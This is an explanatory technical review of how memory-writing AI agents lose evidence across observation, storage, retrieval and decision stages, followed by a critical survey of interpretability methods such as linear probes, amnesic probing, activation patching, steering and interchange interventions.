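In *EvoViM*, Cao, Ju and Zhang (2026) traced failures through all five stages in agents that write their own memory programs. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B on six tasks.

| Task | What the agent does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Card Matching | Finds 72 pairs among 144 cards | 360 |
| DMV-Hard | Browses 100 product pages, then identifies products from altered fragments of their pictures | 124 |
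| MC Gallery | Walks past 16 paintings, then says where given paintings hung | 60 |
| Poster Maze | Explores a maze, then says where given posters hung | 140 |
| Tetris | Drops pieces and clears lines | 100 |
| Pac-Man | Eats dots and avoids ghosts | 100 |

In the product, gallery and maze tasks, the agent learns the questions only after it has finished exploring. The gallery and maze questions include two lures, pictures that never hung there. An agent that answers "not seen" to every question scores 25%.

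At each step after the first, the model decides what to save in a Record phase, then chooses an action in an Act phase. Each phase begins a new conversation that includes the current image. Information from earlier steps can reach the model only through the memory program, either in the prompt or through a tool call. The starting program can save, label, search and redisplay images, but has no code for comparing them.

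To revise the program, the same model reads the records of two practice games, including every tool call and the contents of memory, and traces failures to the operation that lost or misused the evidence. It then rewrites the program, predicts how the score and tool use will change, and keeps notes and analysis scripts for later revisions. The surrounding software calls every tool once on recorded data, which catches broken code but does not show whether the model will call the tools in a real game. The software then plays the same two games with the new program. The revision replaces the old program if the average score rises, or if it ties under stricter conditions. After three rounds, the researchers test the final program on new games, starting with an empty memory. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

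*AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a folder of text files as its memory, a LOG routine for recording what had just happened and a PLAN routine for looking things up before acting. A stronger model read complete games and revised the code. In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent wrote to memory 4.66 times for every search during the LOG routine. Training the agent on a selection of its own memory decisions reduced this to 1.31. Its progress through the game rose from 1.57% to 1.85%, which is within the margin of error, so searching more relative to writing did not clearly improve its play.

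Cao and colleagues adapted AutoMem to visual tasks by showing the model the current image at each request, and used the same model to play and to revise. AutoMem averaged 29.6 to 37.6, depending on the model, compared with 68.9 to 77.2 for EvoViM.

### Where the lost points went

To explain this gap, Cao and colleagues assigned every lost point to the first stage that failed. They used the saved images to check whether the agent had seen the item clearly, the memory contents to check storage, and the tool results to check retrieval. They counted a decision failure if the model had usable evidence but chose wrongly, and an execution failure if it gave no valid answer or failed to carry out its choice. The totals below combine the paper's more detailed categories and are averaged over the six tasks and three models.

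| Stage | Points lost by AutoMem | Points lost by EvoViM |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Stored | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Retrieved | 25.1 | 4.8 |
| Entered into the decision | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| Executed | 4.4 | 2.1 |

AutoMem lost the most at retrieval, mainly because its descriptions fitted several items equally well. In practice games, one version gave six different paintings the same description. This could reasonably be called a storage failure, since AutoMem never recorded the details that mattered. The researchers counted it as a retrieval failure whenever an entry for the item existed, so the line between the two stages is partly a matter of convention.

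EvoViM's largest loss was at the decision stage, but about 10.7 of the 14 points came from Tetris and Pac-Man, where everything the player needs is on the screen, so the loss doesn't show that its agents often ignored their memories. The method also counts only the first failure, so if an agent never saved a painting, the result doesn't show whether it would have ignored the record. The method covers only what passes between the program and the model, so it can't detect a better answer that someone might decode from the model's hidden states.

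### Waiting for a query or printing a suggestion

The clearest case of stored evidence going unused comes from Card Matching. GPT-6.1 Sol's program stored an exact fingerprint of each card it had seen and provided a tool that returned the position of a remembered match. The model followed almost every match the tool returned, but it often didn't call the tool. It missed 49 chances to complete a known pair, 48 of them on steps where it hadn't queried the tool.

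The program had the right answer and a working way to deliver it, so the immediate fault was the model's. The code contributed by making the query optional. It could have run the search every time a card was face up, with little extra computation.

None of these misses affected the score. GPT-6.1 Sol cleared every board, as did the other two models with their own EvoViM programs. The agents had 360 flips, and with perfect memory the best strategy for 72 pairs never needs more than 286 (143 moves), so a player could waste many flips and still finish. The waste does show in second flips. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose a card it had already seen as its second flip, it completed a pair 76.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 100% for Qwen3.8-27B.

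The programs of those two models printed information without being queried. Claude Haiku 5.5's program printed a suggestion when its records contained a match, along with a list of cards not yet seen, and the model followed every suggested match. Qwen3.8-27B's program printed the next flip at every step, and the model always followed it. This supports the idea that models use evidence when a program prints it, but each program ran with a different model, so differences between the models could also explain the result. Running GPT-6.1 Sol with Qwen3.8-27B's program would separate the two explanations.

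Tetris shows a similar pattern, but more of the fault is in the code. Qwen3.8-27B's program, which worked out a placement and printed the next key to press, scored 99.1. Claude Haiku 5.5's program printed a ranked list of placements and scored 75.0. GPT-6.1 Sol's program mostly recorded the model's own observations and plans, and scored 45.8. It had an optional tool for reading the board, but the model had to describe the board's layout and find the falling piece before the tool would calculate anything. The program had no code to rank the possible drops, so calling the tool more often would have given the model only part of what it needed.

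Models also follow printed suggestions that are bad. AutoMem's card program for Claude Haiku 5.5 described each card as a grid of colour words and marked close matches as strong. The model followed 211 of 213 strong suggestions, but only 42% of them completed a pair. In the product task, Qwen3.8-27B's EvoViM program sometimes ranked the correct product first and then printed an instruction not to commit to it, because the lead over second place was too small. It also ruled out any product the model had named in an earlier answer, even if that answer had been wrong. In these cases the models consulted their memory as intended, and the faults were in the code.

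### An archive with and without a matcher

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every image an agent receives in an archive, and the model can look back at them at any point. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, adding the archive and its inspection tool raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 70.05 to 94.10.

Cao and colleagues tried a similar archive on their own tasks with two smaller models. They then added a matcher that searches the archive for the picture in question. In one version the model had to call the matcher itself, and in the other the program ran it at every step and put the best three matches in the prompt.

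| Memory | Products, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gallery, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Products, Qwen3.8-27B | Gallery, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 22.1 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Matcher on request | 57.1 | 25.0 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Matcher at every step | 80.8 | 18.8 | 81.7 | 47.5 |
| EvoViM | 77.1 | 98.8 | 45.4 | 96.3 |

In the product task, the archive contained the right page, but the model had to choose which of many images to open. The fixed memory program that EvoViM started from had the same problem. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it redisplayed 581 images but showed the correct page for only 11 of 240 questions. The model consulted its memory constantly, but the code gave it no good way to search.

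Running the matcher automatically helped both models much more than offering it as a tool. But part of the gain may have come from the text that accompanied each image, such as the page's address, which the automatic version also saved and printed beside the match. Since the address identifies the product, the model received the answer in a more convenient form, as well as without having to call a tool. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the automatic search took about 6,100 seconds of computing per game, compared with 14 for the EvoViM program.

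In the gallery, the automatic matcher slightly lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's score, from 20.0 to 18.8. The matcher usually found the right view of a painting the agent had seen, but a fault in the code meant the program did not link that view to a location. The program also did not judge whether the match was good enough to count as a sighting. Qwen3.8-27B's score still rose from 25.0 to 47.5, so a model can sometimes make up for the missing step.

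Claude Haiku 5.5's own EvoViM program shows what was missing. Its first revision added a matcher and saved cropped paintings under the number of the nearest door and the side they hung on. Some crops cut off part of a painting, so the next revision saved the whole view at each door and worked out the side from the position of the match. It also added an instruction for the model to answer "not seen" unless a match was strong. This program scored 98.8 on new games.

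GPT-6.1 Sol's gallery program had no such rule. Its match scores were mostly lower for lures than for real paintings, but the program left the judgement to the model. The model gave a location for 14 of the 17 lures on which it called the matcher. In this case the scores reached the model, but it did not act on them. A threshold in the code would have prevented most of these errors.

### Recording the wrong thing

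An agent can also consult its memory and find nothing useful there. Cao and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B to write a memory program once, using only the initial instructions, which did not mention the later questions. One of the programs written for the gallery recorded the order in which the agent passed the doors, but the questions were about where each painting hung. Both models scored 13.8 in the gallery, below the 25 they would have got by always answering "not seen".

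A list of doors may be accurate, but it doesn't record which painting hung beside which door. A reminder to check the list would not help the model, though one would probably have helped GPT-6.1 Sol in Card Matching. Giving the model the whole store, as *MemAudit* does, distinguishes the two cases. If nobody could work out the answer from the store, the program didn't record the necessary information. That was the fault here, though the model had written the code without knowing what it would need.

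Sometimes the program can store the right thing, but the model does not ask it to. One variant of EvoViM lacked the detailed feedback and the notes carried over from earlier revisions. The resulting gallery program mentioned saving views only in the description of a tool, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved between zero and six images per game and scored 16.3. The full version prompted the model to save a view at every door, and it saved 13 to 18 and scored 98.8. The save tool worked in both versions, so the problem was that the model did not call it, and a clearer prompt was enough to change this. Two repeats of the reduced variant did save views throughout the walk and scored 85.0 and 78.8.

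The model could have noticed this problem while revising the program, when it saw that the agent had saved only six or seven images in each practice game. But it then tested its matcher as if all 16 images were available, so the test was a poor measure of how well the matcher would work in a real game.

### Labels that the reading code missed

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which the program looked for stored evidence at the right time but could not read it. Organon is an agent that directs other models, called workers, to improve a program over many attempts. It also rewrites its own search procedure as it goes. On AHC008, a programming contest problem, workers labelled their attempts by topic. The search code was supposed to choose branches with untried topics about a quarter of the time.

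The workers wrote the labels in a form that the reading code missed. The paper doesn't give the exact format, but a mismatch of this kind can be very small:

```python
def topic(report):
    for line in report.splitlines():
        if line.startswith("TOPIC:"):
            return line[6:].strip()
    return None
```

If a worker writes "Topic: pruning", this function returns `None`. The search raises no error and keeps choosing programs to improve. Live-variable analysis would miss the fault too, because the code does read the result. The agent discovered the fault when its selection log showed no topic for any attempt. It then made the reading code more tolerant and asked workers to give the label first.

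The fault was entirely in the code that connected the workers' reports to the search. The best score on this problem rose from 3.67 million to 8.88 million during the run, but the fault's effect on the score is unknown because the agent made many other changes and Ahmed and colleagues did not test them separately.

Organon had two similar faults on other problems. In one, the program summarized past attempts using the first line of each report, which was always the same standard opening. In the other, it gave workers the ID number of an earlier attempt instead of its report. A program can catch some of these faults by raising an error when every label is empty or every summary is identical.

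### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

Coding agents often gather evidence by writing tests, short programs that run the code and check whether it behaves correctly. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether this evidence helps. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects, and a simple agent program that lets a model run commands but does not require it to test anything.

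The researchers first compared six models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new tests for 83.0% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for only 0.6% and solved 71.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner wrote tests for 61.6% to 98.6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the tests contributed.

The researchers then changed the instructions for four of the models. The new instructions required at least one test from two models that had rarely or only sometimes written any, and prohibited tests for two that had nearly always written them.

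| Model | Instruction | Problems whose test status changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 322 | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 185 | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 376 | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes in the number of solved problems was statistically significant. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares how many problems went from unsolved to solved with how many went the other way. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the counts were 43 and 56, a difference that chance could easily produce.

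Much of this switching probably has nothing to do with tests. GPT-5.2 wrote no tests in either run for 175 problems, and the outcome still changed for 18 of them (10%). It changed for 36 (11%) of the 322 problems for which GPT-5.2 began writing tests.

The results do not rule out a modest benefit from testing. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer problems, and a rough 95% interval for the change in Kimi K2 Thinking's solve rate runs from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. The effect on input text was much clearer, with Kimi K2 Thinking processing 49% less without tests and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner 33% less. All of these models are about a year old, and newer ones may make better use of tests.

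The study does not show that the agents ignored their test results. A test may confirm what the model already knew or check for the wrong behaviour, and then even reading the result carefully does not help. Chen and colleagues found that the tests contained far more print commands than assertions. An assertion fails if a condition is false, whereas a printed value helps only if the model notices that it is wrong. For the problems it solved with tests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 25 print commands and about five assertions.

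It is therefore unclear whether the fault lay in the tests or in the model that read them. A researcher could find out by replacing a correct test result with a false one before the model receives it, then checking whether the submitted code changes.

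## Testing whether a network uses what a probe can read

To test whether a program uses a stored value, one can replace the value and compare the outputs. The same test works in principle on a neural network, but a network has no variable called `length` to overwrite, so researchers have to edit the hidden state along a direction they have estimated from data. If the estimate is off, the test can show a large effect for a property the network doesn't use, or no effect for one it depends on.

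### What a probe's accuracy shows

Many properties are decodable, partly because hidden states are so large. A linear probe with d weights and a constant can fit any yes-or-no labels for d + 1 examples, apart from special arrangements such as three points on a line. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe can perfectly fit labels assigned to 4,000 examples by coin flips. Testing on new examples reveals the problem, because the probe will be right only about half the time.

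A large hidden state also contains many combinations of the inputs, and new examples do not help with this problem. In the earlier example, a linear probe could not tell whether x and y, each 1 or −1, were equal. But a typical network layer also calculates quantities such as max(0, x + y) and max(0, −x − y). These two add up to 2 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can use them to tell perfectly whether x and y are equal. The network may have calculated both quantities for some other purpose, or because its weights started out random.

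*E02 — Linear Probe*, a guide to the method, notes that a property may be decodable only because the hidden state preserves parts of the input that the model never attends to. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track how deeply nested a string of brackets is. The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any state that holds the two counts. In the transformer, the probe was already perfect at the first layer. One useful baseline is therefore the same probe trained on the raw input. If it does equally well, the network's layers have not made the property any easier to read. A similar baseline uses a copy of the network with random weights.

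Another control measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied whether probes could read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from an early language model called ELMo. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because these tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

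| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

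Later researchers found problems with random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, whereas its random tag never changes, so the control rewards pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so the control measures something about the hidden states as well as the probe. There is also no agreed threshold for selectivity. *E02 — Linear Probe* treats a value above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would meet that threshold on ELMo's second layer but not on its first.

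More recent controls test for a specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated hidden states that led to success on a question from those that led to failure. Success rates varied with position in the text, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts. The average gap in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

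These controls rule out uninteresting reasons for a probe's high score. They don't test whether the network uses the information, and a probe for length in the film-review network would pass them all.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest intervention removes whatever the hidden state holds along one direction. If u is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

h' = h − (u·h)u

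where u·h is how far h extends along u. In the film-review network, projecting out length turns h = (2, −40) into (2, 0). The researcher runs the rest of the network on h' and compares the outputs. If performance drops, the usual conclusion is that the network needs the property, and if it doesn't, that the network can do without it.

A network can encode a property along many directions at once, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated the edit in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. The method is called amnesic because the network has to work as if it had forgotten the property.

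"Amnesic Probing" removes a property from a network's representations, measures the loss in performance, and adds two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, since any large edit may do damage. The second gives the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its final layer. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the loss.

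Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Before any edit, it predicted about 94% of words correctly when the words themselves were visible in the input. The last two columns show its accuracy after the edits.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After random removal | After targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
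| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not track importance, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the method removed very different numbers of directions for different properties. Still, a probe could read the start of a phrase more accurately than the grammatical relation, yet removing the start of a phrase did no harm. The phrase results are evidence against the idea that a network must use any property a probe can read. They apply only to BERT's final step, and Elazar and colleagues think the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When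 they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one point.

The grammatical relation result is much weaker than it looks. BERT's hidden state has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys almost everything, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than the original method.

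They then tried two gentler ways to erase a property. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average hidden state of all other examples to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Both methods erased grammatical relations by removing 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT's predictions therefore seem to depend on something in those directions, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 points under the original method.

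### Copying hidden states between runs

Removing a property can leave the network in a state that no real input would produce. Setting activations to zero is especially prone to this, according to the guidance for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text. Activation patching stays closer to ordinary states by copying activations from another run. Researchers have used it on language models since about 2020, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace some of the activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for different layers and tokens shows where the copied activations affect the answer.

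The inputs determine what the test can detect. Both sentences are in English and both ask for a location, so the test can't find the parts of the model that handle language or recognise the kind of question. Copying from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for language instead. To test whether the film-review network uses length, a researcher needs two reviews of different lengths with exactly the same tone. Otherwise, copying the state also copies the difference in tone.

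The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a network stores p and q in separate places and answers "yes" only if both are true. Both are true in the clean run and false in the corrupted run. Copying the corrupted p into the clean run changes the answer to "no", so a true p is necessary for a "yes". Copying the clean p into the corrupted run leaves the answer at "no" because q is still false, so a true p is not sufficient.

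If the network needs only one of the two to be true, the results reverse. Corrupting p doesn't change the answer while q remains true, but restoring p is enough to bring back "yes". A researcher who tried only one direction of copying would miss p in one of these networks. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from the corrupted run "noising" and copying from the clean run "denoising". Both results depend on the rest of the run. Restoring a late layer can also recover the answer without showing where the network worked it out, because that layer's state already contains what earlier layers computed.

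Barez and colleagues describe a version of patching that uses a probe. It copies only the part of the source input's hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. If the output then moves towards the source input's output, that part of the state is sufficient to move it.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

h' = h + αu

The researcher chooses α, which sets the size and sign of the push. Adding −5 to the tone of the favourable review with h = (2, −40) gives (−3, −40) and changes the output to unfavourable. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first used a trained probe to steer a language model in 2018. Steering has since become a way of controlling models as well as studying them.

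A successful push shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily relies on it, because α may be far larger than any natural variation. For example, a film-review network might output sign(a + 0.001·b), where a measures sentiment and b is the review's length. If a is always at least 1 in size and b never exceeds 200, length contributes at most 0.2 and never changes the decision. Yet a push of α = −5,000 along the length direction can turn a favourable classification into an unfavourable one. Researchers can guard against such misleading results by keeping u·h within the range it covers on ordinary inputs.

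A push that fails to change the output is also hard to interpret. It may be too small, come after the layer that reads the property, or point in a different direction from the one the network reads.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, with a named variable Z, and guesses which part s of the hidden state stores Z. There are two inputs, a base and a source. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to search for s, gives the two operations to compare:

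- run the algorithm on the base, with Z set to the value it has for the source
- run the network on the base, with s set to the value it has for the source

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match. Unlike a drop in performance, a match shows that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. The test is like giving a card player the table from another deck and checking whether the player goes to the pairs in that table.

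*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how a test that swaps hidden values can go wrong. The network decides whether p and q are both true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden values are h = (0.94p − 0.34q, 0.34p + 0.94q), and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. If the network stores p and a researcher replaces the base's value of p with the source's, the output should become "true".

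| Part of the state swapped | Hidden state | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
| First number | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Second number | (−0.34, 1.28) | 0.94 | False |
| Direction (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

Swapping either number alone suggests that the network doesn't store p, when in fact it stores p along a direction that involves both. To swap along a unit vector u, the researcher replaces the base state with

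h_base + (u·(h_source − h_base))u

Geiger and colleagues proposed a method called distributed alignment search, which finds u automatically by starting from a random choice and adjusting it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs.

In one test, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Researchers found a part of the hidden state that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy. A closer look showed that this part consisted of two separate representations, one of each word. Swapping out both words also changes whether the first implies the second, so a perfect score can fit more than one account of what the network stores.

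### A false positive in numbers

A small example shows how an unused property can pass several of these tests. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let them agree on 90% of inputs. The network's hidden state is

h = (a, b + e)

where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network outputs the sign of the first number, which is always a. It never reads b.

A researcher who suspects that it does would fit a probe for b by least squares. The average of a·b is 0.8, the average square of the first hidden number is 1, and that of the second is 2. The probe's two weights therefore satisfy

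w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.8

0.8w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

which gives w ≈ (0.59, 0.26). The probe leans mostly on a, because a matches b 90% of the time, while the sign of the noisy copy of b matches it only 84% of the time. With both, the probe reaches 91%.

Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is u ≈ (0.91, 0.41). After projecting it out, the first hidden number becomes

h'₁ ≈ 0.17a − 0.37(b + e)

The edit flips about 71% of the outputs when a and b agree and about 7% when they disagree. Since a and b agree 90% of the time, it flips 0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 7% ≈ 65% of the outputs overall. One would naturally conclude that the network depends heavily on b.

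The standard controls do not catch the mistake. Projecting out a random direction flips about 24% of the outputs on average, far fewer than the 65% flipped by projecting out the probe's direction. Restoring the correct value of b and retraining the final step would raise accuracy from 35% to at least 90%, because b predicts a so well. Mean projection and LEACE would each flip fewer outputs than projecting out the probe's direction, but still about 36%. Any edit that removes all linear information about b has to damage a, because a predicts b.

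The researcher can solve this problem by fitting the probe on inputs where a and b are independent. The probe's weights then become (0, 0.5), and projecting out that direction does not change the output. Another check is to copy the hidden state from one input (the source) to another (the base) that has the same a but a different b. Copying the whole state never changes the output. Copying only the part along u flips about 32% of outputs when b agrees with a in the base and disagrees in the source, even though both inputs have the same answer.

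In this example, using a helps the probe because the copy of b is noisy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the problem can arise even when the hidden state stores b perfectly. Many ways of training a probe favor the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. If a helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight widens the gap, even when the probe already makes no mistakes without it. The paper also reports experiments on three text tasks and one artificial task. When a classifier did not use a property to begin with, repeated projection either made the classifier less accurate or made it start using the property. The paper concludes that amnesic probing has the same flaw, because it also relies on a probe to locate the property.

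### Why a test can miss a property that the network uses

The opposite error often comes from redundancy. Jiang gives the example of a network that stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, projecting it out leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number just as well. If the network's output depends on the sum of the two numbers, the sum still has the same sign after the edit. If the network reads only the second number, the edit has removed a number the network doesn't use. In both cases, an unchanged output is no evidence that the network doesn't need y.

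Training a new probe after the edit shows whether the property is still there. Jiang tested 60 networks that had to track a running answer, such as whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones. In 58 of them, removing one direction barely reduced the probe's accuracy. On the odd-ones task and one about reordering three items, removing one direction reduced task accuracy by less than 5%. Repeated projection eliminated between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random directions eliminated less than 4%.

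The property Jiang probed was also the answer the networks had to give, so they had to use it somewhere. This makes the experiment a good demonstration of a false negative. It is a poor test for false positives because the networks couldn't leave the property unused. One network performed no worse after its probe accuracy had fallen to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the property could have survived in a form that linear probes can't read.

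Complete removal is harder in larger networks. Jiang tested two pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million weights, on the odd-or-even and bracket tasks. Removing up to 256 of 768 directions reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

Later parts of a network can also make up for the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in GPT-2, components that contribute little until a researcher disables the component that normally does the work. In one measurement, the backups recovered about 70% of what the original component had added to the right answer's score. The test then shows only the remaining 30%, which is usually still visible but makes the component's role easy to mistake for a minor one.

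The way researchers fit the probe may also make its direction differ from the one the network uses. They often rescale every number in the hidden state to have the same spread, then divide each of the probe's weights by the original spread to undo this. A number with a spread of 0.01 then gets 100 times the weight of an equally informative number with a spread of 1. Removing the resulting direction may barely alter the hidden state. Jiang found this in the pretrained version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.02%, but the hidden state varied no more along that direction than along a random one. Removing 256 directions reduced accuracy by 89%.

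Even a good direction can give a misleading result if it is tested at the wrong layer. On the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at Mamba's last layer, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points. Pythia, a pretrained transformer, showed a similar gap between the layer where the probe was most accurate and the layer where the edit had the largest effect.

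### Edits that activate idle pathways

Swapping along a direction that researchers trained to change the output can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can open a pathway that ordinary runs never use, making the network behave as if a property had changed. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The network stores h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The first number is disconnected, which means the output ignores it. The second is dormant, which means it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't. The third carries x to the output.

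Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The two states differ only in the first and third numbers, but the swap splits the difference of 4 in the first number equally between the first and second. The base state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network would give the same output if the researcher had swapped the third number, which this edit leaves unchanged.

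Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John in a shop and stops just before naming the person John hands the milk to, the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, both in the hidden state and in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from that layer. The first column of results shows how much of the model's preference for the right name was lost on average, where 100% means the preference is gone.

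| What they copied | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that the next step ignores. Most of the effect vanished for the direction in the MLP layer, but most of it remained for the one in the hidden state. They concluded that the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion" and that the hidden-state direction was a genuine representation of the order of the names.

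Several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to the third number of the copying network and showed that this number, which everyone accepts as the real carrier of the signal, would count as an illusion too. The output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so a change along (0, −1, 2) has no effect, and the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), is partly made up of this disconnected direction. Removing the disconnected part reduces the effect of the swap to a fifth. With the inputs above, the output becomes 1.8 instead of the 5 that the full swap gives.

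In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the learned direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, because several components contribute to the same signal. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since the "illusory" direction can play the role of the real one if the hidden numbers are rotated.

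The reply makes a good case that removing the disconnected part is too strict as a general test, but it doesn't remove the worry about the MLP layer, where one direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping each perpendicular part of a hidden state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

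In the copying network, for instance, swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and swapping the third number raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of swapping the whole state. A search that favors larger effects will tend to pick the parts that move the output most in the desired direction and leave out those that move it the other way.

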